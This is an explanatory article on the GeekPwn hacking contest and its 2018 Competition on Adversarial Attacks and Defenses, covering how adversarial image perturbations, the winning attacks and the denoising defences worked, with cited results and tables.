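# GeekPwn and its Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD)

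## What was GeekPwn, and why did a device-hacking contest take up AI?

GeekPwn was a Chinese contest for security researchers ("pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a machine). Entrants tried to break into phones, routers, cameras and other consumer products in front of an audience, and won cash if they succeeded. The Shanghai security company Keen launched the contest in 2014 and ran it once or twice a year. In 2018 GeekPwn added the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), which it organised with researchers from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and from the University of California, Berkeley. Some CAAD entrants wrote programs that altered photographs very slightly so that image-recognition software would mislabel them, and others wrote software meant to label the altered photographs correctly.

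Much of the English-language material on GeekPwn consists of press releases from Keen and articles that GeekPwn paid for. Independent reporting covers the main facts of its early years but less of the detail.

### Keen and the device contests

Wang Qi, who also goes by Daniel Wang, founded Keen in 2011 after working at Microsoft, according to both Vice, which profiled him in 2015, and TechNode (2018), in an interview that GeekPwn sponsored. At Microsoft China he had been technical leader of the security response center, as reported in Sixth Tone's *White Hat, Black Hat* (2024). (Sixth Tone attaches the year 2011 to DarkNavy, a company that Wang ran later. This is probably a confusion with Keen.)

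Keen made its name at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that began at a Vancouver security conference in 2007, according to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*. Vice reported that at the 2015 contest, a Keen member and a partner from the Chinese internet company Tencent broke into the PDF viewer Adobe Reader in one minute and earned $22,500 each. The team broke into Adobe Flash in 30 seconds and earned $60,000. These times are a little misleading because contestants build their attacks beforehand. Before the 2014 contest, one Keen member shut himself in a rented room for two months to study his targets' code. In January 2016 the team became Tencent Keen Security Lab, while Wang remained chief executive of Keen and kept GeekPwn.

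GeekPwn applied the Pwn2Own idea to consumer gadgets. For the first contest, in 2014, the organisers raised $500,000 in prizes across five categories: vehicles, home appliances, wearables, entertainment devices, and phones and tablets. These figures come from *$500,000 Prize Hacking Contest Prepared by GeekPwn to Attract Top White-Hat Hackers* (2014), an announcement by Trustlook, a partner company. Most manufacturers refused to attend, and some shut down their servers for fear of a public hack. Network failures cut the broadcast short, and the organisers eventually called the event off, according to Sixth Tone. By 2015, however, Microsoft and Google, both clients of Keen, had some involvement in GeekPwn.

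Entrants had to show a working attack on a real product, using a flaw the maker had not yet fixed. Keen's stated policy was responsible disclosure, meaning the organisers reported each flaw to the manufacturer so it could fix the product. *Winners of GeekPwn Hacking Contest Pocket Over USD150,000 in Prize Money* (PR Newswire, 2016), Keen's release on its 2016 Macau contest, describes the policy but gives no deadline for repairs or date for publishing the details. The practice seems to have continued, as crownless (2019), posting live from the October 2019 contest on the Chinese security forum Kanxue, reported that the organisers would send flaws in three brands of phone to the makers and help fix them. By 2018, GeekPwn claimed a total of hundreds of critical flaws over eight events.

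At the Macau contest on 12 May 2016, entrants won nearly RMB 1 million (about $150,000) for hacking dozens of products. The security firm Chaitin Technology won RMB 420,000 of that for hacking ten routers and a camera. A Tencent team earned RMB 200,000 for taking over a Microsoft Surface Pro 4 with a malicious PDF file.

Keen gave most publicity to Cao Yue, a doctoral student at the University of California, Riverside, who hijacked internet connections. Computers exchange most internet data through a protocol called TCP, which labels each connection with a port number and each piece of data with a sequence number. To insert forged data, an outsider has to match both numbers, and there are over 280 trillion possible combinations, too many to try one by one. Cao had found a flaw in the way Linux handles TCP that let him work out both numbers in one or two minutes, according to Keen's other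 release on the event, from PR Newswire (2016). In the demonstration, a fake login page appeared on a news site the victim was reading, and whatever the victim typed into it showed up on Cao's computer. The prize was RMB 150,000.

### The turn to AI

GeekPwn's second event of 2016 took place in Shanghai and Silicon Valley at once, and it was still mainly a device contest. Nick Stephens, of the hacking team Shellphish, won the top prize of about $50,000 for breaking into the protected zone of a Huawei phone. But the guests also included Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI (Briodagh, 2016, *Hackers Highlight Vulnerabilities of Leading Smart Devices*). According to the biography that accompanied his talk *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), Goodfellow was already well known as the inventor of generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. One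 produces fake data, and the other learns to tell it from real data.

At GeekPwn he showed a photograph of a panda to which he had added small changes. People still saw a panda, but an image classifier labelled it a gibbon. This account comes from another sponsored article in TechNode (2018). The picture came from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. Researchers in the field already knew it well, but it was presumably less familiar to an audience of device hackers.

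Wang told TechNode that his interest began when he came across what the article called a "generational confrontation network", almost certainly a mistranslation of "generative adversarial network". He wondered whether he could produce a "dirty sample" that would confuse an AI system, and found that simple changes were enough to fool simple systems. He also argued, as he did about all products, that developers put function before security. Nobody, he said, designs a car by starting with the airbag. Flaws therefore exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and each one that a friendly hacker finds is one fewer for a criminal to use. He thought AI developers would benefit from looking at their systems as an attacker would. This is a reason to test AI models, although they fail differently from routers in one important respect.

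### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A digital photograph is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel, and altering the photograph means changing those numbers. The contest images measured 299 by 299 pixels, according to a copy of the 2017 competition's toolkit on GitHub, so each one consists of 268,203 numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score.

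The attacker works under a perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change. If ε is 16, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is much harder because the model must give one particular wrong label, chosen in advance.

Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced the simplest well-known recipe for such an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

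x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered image, and y is the correct label. The loss J measures how wrong the model's answer is. It is low when the model gives the correct label a high score and high when it does not. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel value, which shows how fast the loss changes as that value increases slightly. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The attacker therefore raises or lowers nearly every pixel value by the full ε, whichever increases the loss.

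The calculation is almost the same as the one used to train a model. In training, a developer computes how the loss depends on the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce it. The attacker computes how the loss depends on the pixels and adjusts those to increase it, without changing the weights.

A toy example shows why such small changes can matter so much. Suppose a model has only two labels, panda and gibbon, and scores a photograph 10 points higher for panda. Suppose also that raising any pixel value by one unit shifts this lead by 0.0001 points, upward for some pixels and downward for others. With ε = 1, the attacker changes every value by one unit in whichever direction shrinks the lead. A value of 120 becomes 121 or 119, a difference nobody could see. Together, though, the 268,203 changes shrink the lead by about 26.8 points (268,203 × 0.0001), which puts panda 16.8 points behind.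 Under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the probability of "panda" drops from 99.995% to about one in 20 million.

The attack works because all the tiny changes push the lead in the same direction. With random noise of the same size, each value moves up or down by one unit at random, so most of the effects cancel and the lead typically shifts by only about 0.05 points (0.0001 times the square root of 268,203).

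Over short distances, real networks often behave as if they were linear like this toy model. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, saw the method's relative success in non-targeted attacks as a sign of this. In the 2014 paper, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), one network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were not subtle, since ε was 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the panda example, the model's confidence went from 58% for "panda" to 99% for "gibbon", according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. Goodfellow explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that this change was too small to alter the ordinary 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the panda as a normal image file would therefore have erased the attack. Contest entrants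 had to save their images as ordinary PNG files, so they needed changes of at least one unit on the 0 to 255 scale.

A single step of this kind takes little computation but is fairly weak, especially if the defender expects it. A common improvement, the basic iterative method, takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time and clips any pixel value that moves more than ε from the original.

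Both methods need the gradient, and to compute it directly the attacker must be able to see inside the model, which is called the white-box case. In the black-box case, the attacker cannot see inside. Some black-box attackers can send the model test images and observe its answers, while others have no access to it at all. An attacker with no access can still build an adversarial example on their own model and hope that it also fools the hidden one. Researchers call this transfer, and it happens surprisingly often. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. Attacking several models at once, called an ensemble, can improve the odds, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

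The most popular defence in the research literature at the time was adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and adds them to the training data with their correct labels, so the model learns to classify them correctly. It helps, but Kurakin and colleagues listed several drawbacks. The model tends to resist only the attack used in training. It may also learn to produce useless gradients, which stops an attacker who relies on them but leaves the model about as easy to fool as before with examples transferred from another model.

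GeekPwn's routine of finding a flaw, reporting it and having the maker fix it did not carry over easily to image classifiers. A manufacturer that hears of a flaw in its router can usually find the faulty code and correct it, but when a classifier misreads a panda, there is no faulty line of code to correct. In 2018 Kurakin and colleagues wrote that no known defence was yet completely satisfactory. A contest in this area therefore needed people working on defences as well as attacks.

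### The competition at NIPS 2017

Google Brain had already built a competition on adversarial attacks and defenses. Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow (by then back at Google) and Samy Bengio ran it for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It was one of five competitions accepted that year from 23 proposals, and it ran from 4 July to 1 October 2017, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017). There was no prize money, but the best entrants were invited to present their work.

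The organisers wanted a contest because it would give better evidence of how well defences work. Researchers usually test their own defences against attacks they have chosen themselves, and a new attack may defeat a defence the following month. Kurakin and colleagues argued that it is more informative to have independent teams attack the defences, with both sides trying to win. They considered this weaker evidence than a mathematical proof of security, but much closer to a real attack than a defender's own tests.

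The competition had three tracks: non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defence. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers could not query the defences while building their adversarial examples, so they had to rely on transfer or guess which publicly available models the defenders would use. The organisers set the perturbation limit, ε, at 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100 images, and programs had 500 seconds per batch.

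The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 of these to practise on and kept 5,000 secret for the final round, so that nobody could tune a program to the test. The final round drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Running every attack against every defence on 5,000 images takes up to 83 million classifications, which is why the organisers set a time limit and used 100 cloud machines.

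An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly. The final score was in effect an average over all opponents, so a defence could rank high even if one attack beat it almost every time.

Sharma and colleagues recall that the organisers also required entrants to open-source their submissions. In *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, for example, Akiba describes his team's non-targeted attack, which came fourth, and notes that they put the code on GitHub. Entrants to later contests could therefore start from the best programs of 2017.

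Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the invited speaker at the competition's conference session in December, according to the programme in Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017), *Competition I*. The following May, GeekPwn launched CAAD with Song, Kurakin and Goodfellow as co-directors. CAAD kept the three tracks and what Sharma and colleagues call "nearly identical rules", apart from a larger ε and a tighter time limit.

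## How did the 2018 online competition work, and how did the best attacks win?

Registration for the CAAD online competition ran from 10 May to 31 August 2018, and each entrant submitted a program for one or more of the three tracks, according to TechNode's sponsored article *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018). The organisers announced the winners in Shanghai on 24 October. GeekPwn (2018) counted nearly a hundred teams in its results release of 27 November.

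The advisers and judges included Kurakin, Song and Zhu Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhu also instructed TSAIL, a Tsinghua team that had won all three tracks in 2017 and entered all three again. His dual role probably mattered little, because the rankings came from running programs against each other, which left judges little to decide.

GeekPwn gave these rankings and prizes for the two attack tracks, without any scores:

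| Place | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Prize per track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | $16,000 |
| 2 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | $9,000 |
| 3 | TSAIL | NorthwestSec | $6,000 |
| 4 | NorthwestSec | Teaflow | $1,000 |
| 5 | Teaflow | RNG | $1,000 |

The team ysharma1126 consisted of Yash Sharma, Tien-Dung Le and Moustafa Alzantot. It also came third in the defence track, which had the same prizes, and so became overall champion. Its two first prizes of $16,000 and third prize of $6,000 add up to $38,000. This is almost certainly the same $38,000 that the release says the champion "also took home" in special awards. The listed prizes for all three tracks add up to $99,000, so a separate $38,000 award would bring the total well above the $100,000 that GeekPwn gave.

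Rule changes from 2017 affected which attacks worked best. In 2017 the perturbation limit, ε, varied between 4 and 16, and a program received the value only when it ran. In 2018 the limit was always 32, and entrants knew this in advance. An attack could change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 68 to 132, a change that people can probably see in smooth areas such as sky.

The time limit fell from five seconds per image to one, because programs now had 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images instead of 500 seconds for 100. A faster graphics processor partly made up for this. The larger ε helped all attacks, but the shorter time limit hurt those that needed a lot of computation for each image, such as the best attack of 2017.

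### The momentum attack

TSAIL had won both attack tracks in 2017 with a method it later published as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks With Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2018). The method addresses a problem for attackers who develop attacks on their own models and rely on them transferring to others. The single large step of the fast gradient sign method often fails because the loss does not keep rising in a straight line over larger distances. The smaller steps of the basic iterative method fool the attacker's own models far more reliably, but the resulting attack tends to exploit quirks of those models and often fails against others.

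TSAIL kept the small steps and made each one depend on the earlier gradients as well as the current one:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attacker starts with the original image x₀ and a running total g₀ of zero. In each round, they compute the gradient of the loss and divide it by the sum of its absolute values (the term with the double bars), so that rounds with large gradients do not dominate the total. They then multiply the running total by a decay factor μ and add the scaled gradient to it. TSAIL set μ to 1 in its non-targeted attack, so old gradients kept their full weight. Every pixel value then moves up or down by α, according to the sign of the total. Since α is ε divided by the number of rounds, no value can move more than ε overall.

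Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is +3 in the first round, −1 in the second and +1 in the third. The basic iterative method moves the value up, down and up, for a net gain of one step. With momentum, the running total is 3, then 2, then 3, so the value goes up three times. A brief reversal, which may be a quirk of the model at that spot, no longer changes the direction.

TSAIL ran this attack against an ensemble of eight models, four of them with adversarial training. It took a weighted average of the models' raw scores for each label and computed the loss from that average, as if the eight were a single model. The non-targeted version ran for ten rounds and fooled the 2017 defences 78% of the time on average, compared with 35% for the organisers' fast gradient sign baseline, according to Kurakin and colleagues.

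This was slow, because each round needs a gradient through all eight models. TSAIL's program, the best attack of 2017, typically took 423 seconds per 100 images that year, or over four seconds per image. To meet the new limit, Sharma and colleagues had to use either fewer models or fewer rounds. They kept all eight models, since a varied ensemble helps transfer, and cut the rounds from ten to seven. They submitted this version to a development round, where it came seventh.

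### A network trained in advance

Their alternative was an adversarial transformation network, a neural network that takes a photograph and produces an adversarial example directly. Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer had proposed the idea in 2017, and Akiba's team, iwiwi, had used it that year in an attack that placed fourth.

To train such a network, the developer feeds it a photograph x and gets back a perturbation a(x), with no value larger than ε. They add this to the photograph, run existing classifiers on the result and compute the loss J. They then adjust the attack network's weights, but not the classifiers', to increase that loss, and repeat with many other photographs. The network learns what kind of perturbation fools the classifiers in general, so the developer doesn't have to work one out from scratch for each new image.

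Nearly all the computing happens before the contest, when no time limit applies. Akiba's team trained its program on 128 graphics processors against eight classifiers at once. In the contest, the program typically needed 76 seconds per 100 images, while the other four top-five teams needed over 420. It would have met the 2018 limit of one second per image even on the older processors.

The trained network flattened fine textures, such as the panda's fur, and added patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers labelled the results "jigsaw puzzle", whatever the photograph showed. Akiba noted that nobody had trained the network to do this. "Jigsaw puzzle" is one of the standard labels, and it was evidently an easy wrong answer to trigger.

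Sharma and colleagues took a network trained for ε up to 16, generated a perturbation at 16 and multiplied it by two:

x′ = x + 2 · a(x)

Sharma and colleagues won the 2018 non-targeted track just by doubling the perturbations from an existing attack network. Doubling is crude, but a non-targeted attack needs only some wrong label, and they reasoned that a larger push in a bad direction would do more damage. The network was probably the one from iwiwi's team, which placed fourth in 2017. That team's public code, *nips17 adversarial attack*, included a link to the trained network, and Sharma and colleagues describe the same set-up of eight classifiers and the same jigsaw effect. They also mention that they lacked the resources to train a network for the targeted track, where none was available.

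They tested the attacks on the 1,000 practice images. The table shows the percentage of images that each model or defence labelled wrongly.

| Model or defence | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign | Momentum (8 models, 7 rounds) | Trained network, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary training | 3.1 | 72.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarial training | 3.5 | 15.2 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
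| NASNet, ordinary training | 1.9 | 33.9 | 92.9 | 100 |
| 2017 champion defence | 1.7 | 18.6 | 69.9 | 100 |
| 2017 runner-up defence | 2.9 | 14.6 | 71.5 | 99.9 |
| Sharma and colleagues' "2 MSB" defence | 10.7 | 26.7 | 60.4 | 98.0 |
| Sharma and colleagues' "Dropout" defence | 22.2 | 46.2 | 60.8 | 66.7 |

The winning defence from 2017 classified about 30% of images correctly against the momentum attack and none against the trained network. Only "Dropout" worked at all, and it did so by processing the images so heavily that it mislabelled over a fifth of the unaltered ones.

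These are only partly tests of transfer, because the attackers' ensembles included two of the four classifiers inside the champion defence and the single classifier inside the runner-up. Against those defences, the attacks mainly had to overcome the processing that came before classification. NASNet is a cleaner test because neither ensemble contained it, and the trained network's lead there was smaller, at 100% to 92.9%.

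Sharma and colleagues attributed the trained network's success to the time limit, which did not apply to training. This seems to be only part of the reason, because the same kind of attack still did much better than a momentum attack when another team let the momentum attack run its full ten rounds.

### The other trained networks, and a disputed ranking

That team was from the University of Science and Technology of China. In *CAAD 2018: Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack* (Xiaoyi Dong, Zhang and Yu, 2018), it describes two attack networks, which differ in the loss they were trained to reduce. (Xiaoyi Dong is not the Yinpeng Dong of the momentum attack.)

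The better network used a loss based on the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. The loss is positive while the original label ranks first and negative once a wrong label does. For a panda image, probabilities of 0.6 for "panda" and 0.3 for "gibbon" give a loss of 0.3. If the perturbation changes these to 0.2 for "panda" and 0.7 for "gibbon", the loss is −0.5. Reducing the loss therefore shrinks the original label's lead and then widens the wrong label's lead.

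Training against several classifiers could keep improving results on one that was already fooled, at the expense of the others. The team prevented this by setting a floor of −0.9 on each classifier's loss. Once the wrong label leads by 0.9, that classifier no longer affects training.

The second network altered the image to maximize the change in the features the classifier computes just before its last pooling layer. This worked less well.

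While training both networks, the team also added random noise to each adversarial example before passing it to the classifiers. The noise disrupts perturbations that depend on exact pixel values, so the network has to learn more robust ones. Replacing the noise with small filter networks gave no consistent benefit.

In one experiment the team built every attack against a single classifier, Inception-v3, with ε at 16, and tested them on seven other models. The momentum attack changed the label of 31% of images on average, and the better trained network changed 90%. Without the noise step, the network's average fell to 82%, mostly because of the two models with adversarial training, where its rate dropped from 83% to 58% and from 80% to 47%.

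However, the attack's success rate against one unseen model fell from 93% to 34% when the team enlarged the images, shrank them and returned them to their original size before classification. The momentum attack's rate fell from 38% to 25%. The trained network also did poorly when ε was below about 8, but this didn't matter in the contest, where ε was 32.

For the contest, the team trained its attack networks against ten classifiers. The best network changed the labels that two of those classifiers gave to 99.8% and 99.7% of images, compared with about 95% on both for the 2017 winner. Because the network was trained against both classifiers, these figures are weak evidence of how it did against other teams' defences.

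Dong, Zhang and Yu state that these networks won second and third place in the non-targeted track, under the team names Hooin Zira and DLight. But GeekPwn's release lists Labmem2018 second and TSAIL third. Labmem2018 may be Hooin Zira under another name, as the release does not list its members. Third place is harder to reconcile, because GeekPwn also states separately in the release that TSAIL finished in the top three of every track.

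GeekPwn lists a team called "dlight" in fourth place in the defence track, with members from the Chinese AI company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Dong is probably connected to this team, because his university e-mail name is "dlight" and he later wrote *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) with researchers from a laboratory that the same company and university run jointly. This doesn't establish who came second and third in the non-targeted track. The other teams' own accounts of their places agree with GeekPwn's list.

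### Smoothing and resizing in the targeted attack

In the 2017 targeted track, attacks had to produce one specific label out of 1,000, which made transfer between models almost impossible. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it concentrated on well-known public models, hoping defenders would use them. This approach won with a score of 40%.

Sharma and colleagues confirmed that more computation would not help by running TSAIL's attack for 1,000 rounds, about a hundred times what the 2018 limit allowed. Its success rate against the 2017 champion defence was still 0%.

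They then tried two changes to the attack. The first was to randomly resize and pad the image in every round before computing the gradient. Because the input changes each round, the perturbation has to work across many versions of the image. Cihang Xie and colleagues had proposed this in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). Their attack reached an average success rate of 73.0% against top 2017 defences and baselines, 6.6 percentage points above the winning 2017 attack. Xie had also built the runner-up defence of 2017, which used the same random resizing and padding to disrupt attackers' perturbations.

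Random resizing made targeted attacks transfer, but slowly. Against the champion defence, it succeeded on only 0.05% of images after ten rounds, which was all the time limit allowed. It succeeded on 16.2% after 100 rounds and 68.9% after 1,000.

The second change was to smooth the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, giving closer entries more weight. For example, if three neighbouring entries are +5, −4 and +5, and the weights are a quarter, a half and a quarter, the middle entry becomes 1.25 − 2 + 1.25 = 0.5. Its sign is now positive, so the attack changes the middle pixel in the same direction as its neighbours. The resulting perturbation has broader patches and less fine speckle.

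With ten rounds, the percentages of practice images that received the chosen wrong label were as follows:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarial training | NASNet | 2017 champion defence | 2017 runner-up defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 99.7 | 87.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 |
| With random resizing | 73.5 | 17.9 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 17.6 |
| With smoothing | 99.8 | 82.4 | 29.6 | 62.9 | 45.3 |
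| With both | 98.1 | 72.7 | 45.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

Smoothing improved the attack most. It raised the success rate against the champion defence from 0% to about 63% and added almost no running time, while random resizing gave no further gain there. Resizing helped against NASNet and the runner-up defence, but the runner-up result overstates its benefit because the attack was built using the same processing as that defence. Even the combined attack succeeded on no more than 0.15% of images against the team's own two defences.

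The winning entry used both changes but resized the image in only about half of the rounds, which makes it easier to fool the models in the ensemble. It also dropped Inception-v3, which the team thought defenders were unlikely to use, and attacked the five publicly available adversarially trained models.

The fifth-placed entry in the 2017 non-targeted track had already used gradient smoothing to encourage transfer, according to toshi-k's *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*. The same entrant also tried it in the targeted track, found that it sometimes made the attack worse, and applied it cautiously. NorthwestSec, which placed third in the 2018 targeted track, built its attack on toshi-k's code, according to a summary of the team's report on the Chinese blog site CSDN.

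RNG, which placed fifth, also relied on an earlier idea. Its attack, described in *CAAD 2018: Iterative Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Zhang and Yu, 2018), adds up the losses of six models and saves time by skipping any model it has already fooled. The equations are essentially the same as those Kurakin and colleagues give for FatFingers, which placed third among the targeted attacks in 2017.

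Sharma and colleagues could not explain why smoothing worked so well. NorthwestSec offered an explanation in a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2018, *How to Leverage the Open Source Information*. It said that some defences make a model's gradients jagged, which creates many points where an attack gets stuck, and that smoothing removes these points. If this were the main reason, smoothing should also make the models in the attacker's own ensemble easier to fool. But with smoothing, the success rate against the adversarially trained model in the ensemble fell slightly, from 87.4% to 82.4%.

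Another possibility is that broad patches survive processing that removes fine speckle. A 2017 entrant whose defence blurred its input reported, in a paper by Kurakin and colleagues, that smoothed adversarial examples fooled such defences as much as 50 to 60% of the time. This would fit the result against the champion defence, which tries to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. But NASNet has no such step, and smoothing still raised the attack's success rate against it from 0.12% to 29.6%.

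## How well did the defences hold, and do the results still stand?

The best defence in the 2018 online competition scored 50.6%, compared with 95.3% in 2017. For 2018, the organisers doubled the largest perturbation limit, to ε = 32, and scored defences much more harshly, so the lower score does not mean that defences got worse.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2017 a defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks, but in 2018 an image counted as correct only if the defence gave the right label to all 48 attackers' versions of it. The winning team's paper, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), calls the 2018 rule the "all-or-nothing" criterion.

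If each of the 48 attackers independently fooled a defence on 5% of images, the defence would score 95% under the 2017 rule but only about 8.5% under the 2018 rule. The second figure is 0.95⁴⁸, the probability that an image survives all 48 attacks.

Real attacks are not independent, because many entrants started from the same public code and built their attacks on the same public models. Some photographs are also easier to push towards a wrong label, whoever attacks them. If all 48 attackers fooled the defence on the same 5% of images, it would still score 95%, but if each fooled it on a different 5%, 20 attackers would be enough to bring the score to zero. A score under this rule therefore depends on the number and variety of attackers as well as on the defence.

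A defence can never score higher than its accuracy against its most damaging opponent. Kurakin and colleagues worked out that accuracy for the 2017 entries after the contest, although it did not count towards the ranking:

| 2017 rank | Defence | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy against the worst attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
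| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3 | 1.9 |

TSAIL's winning defence could therefore have scored at most 11.8% under the new rule, even against the 2017 attacks at the 2017 limits. The defence with the highest worst-case score came only 24th.

### Why the leading defences of 2017 failed

TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a neural network that tries to remove the perturbation before a classifier processes the image. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) reports that a denoiser trained in the obvious way, by minimising the pixel difference between the cleaned image and the original, was almost useless against attacks built on the classifier. At ε = 16, accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. The denoiser removed much of the perturbation, but the small remaining errors grew from layer to layer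 inside the classifier.

The team therefore trained the denoiser on a different loss:

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here x is the original photograph, x̂ is the cleaned version of the altered one, and f is the classifier's output at one of its last layers. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. This loss is low when the classifier's output for the cleaned image matches its output for the original, even if the pixels differ. Accuracy in the same test rose to 67% or 69%, depending on which layer's output the team used. The cleaned images were noisier than the altered ones. The denoiser was partly adding its own perturbation, which helped the classifier.

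TSAIL's contest entry averaged the scores of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. TSAIL trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16.

The runner-up, iyswim, enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 310 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331 pixels. It did this 30 times per image and averaged the classifier's outputs. The idea was that a perturbation depends on the exact position of each pixel, so a small shift may disrupt it. The same adversarially trained classifier scored 77.3% without this step and 92.4% with it.

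Most of the evidence for TSAIL's denoiser came from tests against attackers who did not know about it. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that others would call their "white-box" attacks oblivious, meaning that the attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser. According to Sharma and colleagues, other researchers with full access to both defences defeated them in 2018.

The denoiser also failed against attackers without such access. Xie and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used five of the best 2017 attacks, at ε = 32 and with all-or-nothing scoring. The denoiser classified 0.04% of the images correctly, or about 20 out of 50,000.

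Most of the damage came from two of the five attacks, iwiwi's trained attack network and toshi-k's attack with smoothed gradients. Without these two, accuracy was 13.4%. The two attacks used the same ideas that Sharma's team used to win in 2018. TSAIL had trained its denoiser on the fast gradient sign method and iterative attacks, and had suggested adding trained attack networks later. The denoiser seems to have learned to undo little beyond the kinds of attack it was trained on. The larger ε must have hurt it too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 winners also trained at ε = 16 and their model did far better at 32.

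### The winning defence

The 2018 winners were Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins University, and Yuxin Wu, Laurens van der Maaten and Kaiming He of Facebook AI Research. Xie, who built iyswim's defence, was an intern at Facebook at the time.

Their model used adversarial training on a scale that most entrants lacked the computing power for. Earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had used only the single-step fast gradient sign method, according to Liao and colleagues. Xie's team used projected gradient descent, which is the basic iterative method with a random starting point. Before each update to the model's weights, their system ran 30 steps of this attack on every image in the batch, then trained the model only on the altered images. This took roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training one 152-layer network, ResNet-152, took 52 hours on 128 graphics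 processors, equivalent to about nine months on a single processor.

The second ingredient was a change to the network itself. Each layer of an image classifier produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in the picture the layer has detected some pattern. Xie and colleagues noticed that a perturbation too small to matter in the pixels produced strong false signals all over these maps. They added blocks that replace the features at each location with a weighted average over the whole image, a method called non-local means:

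yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the list of features at location i, and yᵢ is the list that replaces it. The sum runs over every location j. The weight f(xᵢ, xⱼ) is generally larger the more alike the features at the two locations are, and C(x) rescales the result. In the version that worked best, the weights were

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) / √d)

where θ and φ are transformations that the network learns, d is the number of features per location, and C(x) is the sum of the weights. This is the same calculation as self-attention in transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

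For example, suppose a feature should have the value 2 at three similar patches of fur, but a perturbation has raised it to 5 at one of them. If that patch has a weight of 0.4 and the other two have weights of 0.3 each, its new value is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.2. This reduces the error from 3 to 1.2.

Averaging can also erase real detail. The block therefore passes the averaged features through another learned transformation and adds the result to the original features. Removing that transformation lowered accuracy against a 100-round attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network failed to train when the addition was removed.

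### How much each part contributed

The winning entry, a ResNeXt-101 network with averaging blocks throughout, scored 50.6%, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. Of the more than 20 entries, all but these two scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%. The runner-up was presumably TSAIL, because GeekPwn placed that team in the top three of every track and Sharma's team came third.

Xie and colleagues published a breakdown for ResNet-152 in their test with five 2017 attacks, but not for the winning entry. That test also used an ε of 32 and all-or-nothing scoring.

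| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 43.1 |
| With four added blocks that do no averaging | 44.1 |
| With four averaging blocks | 46.4 |
| With averaging blocks throughout the network | 49.5 |

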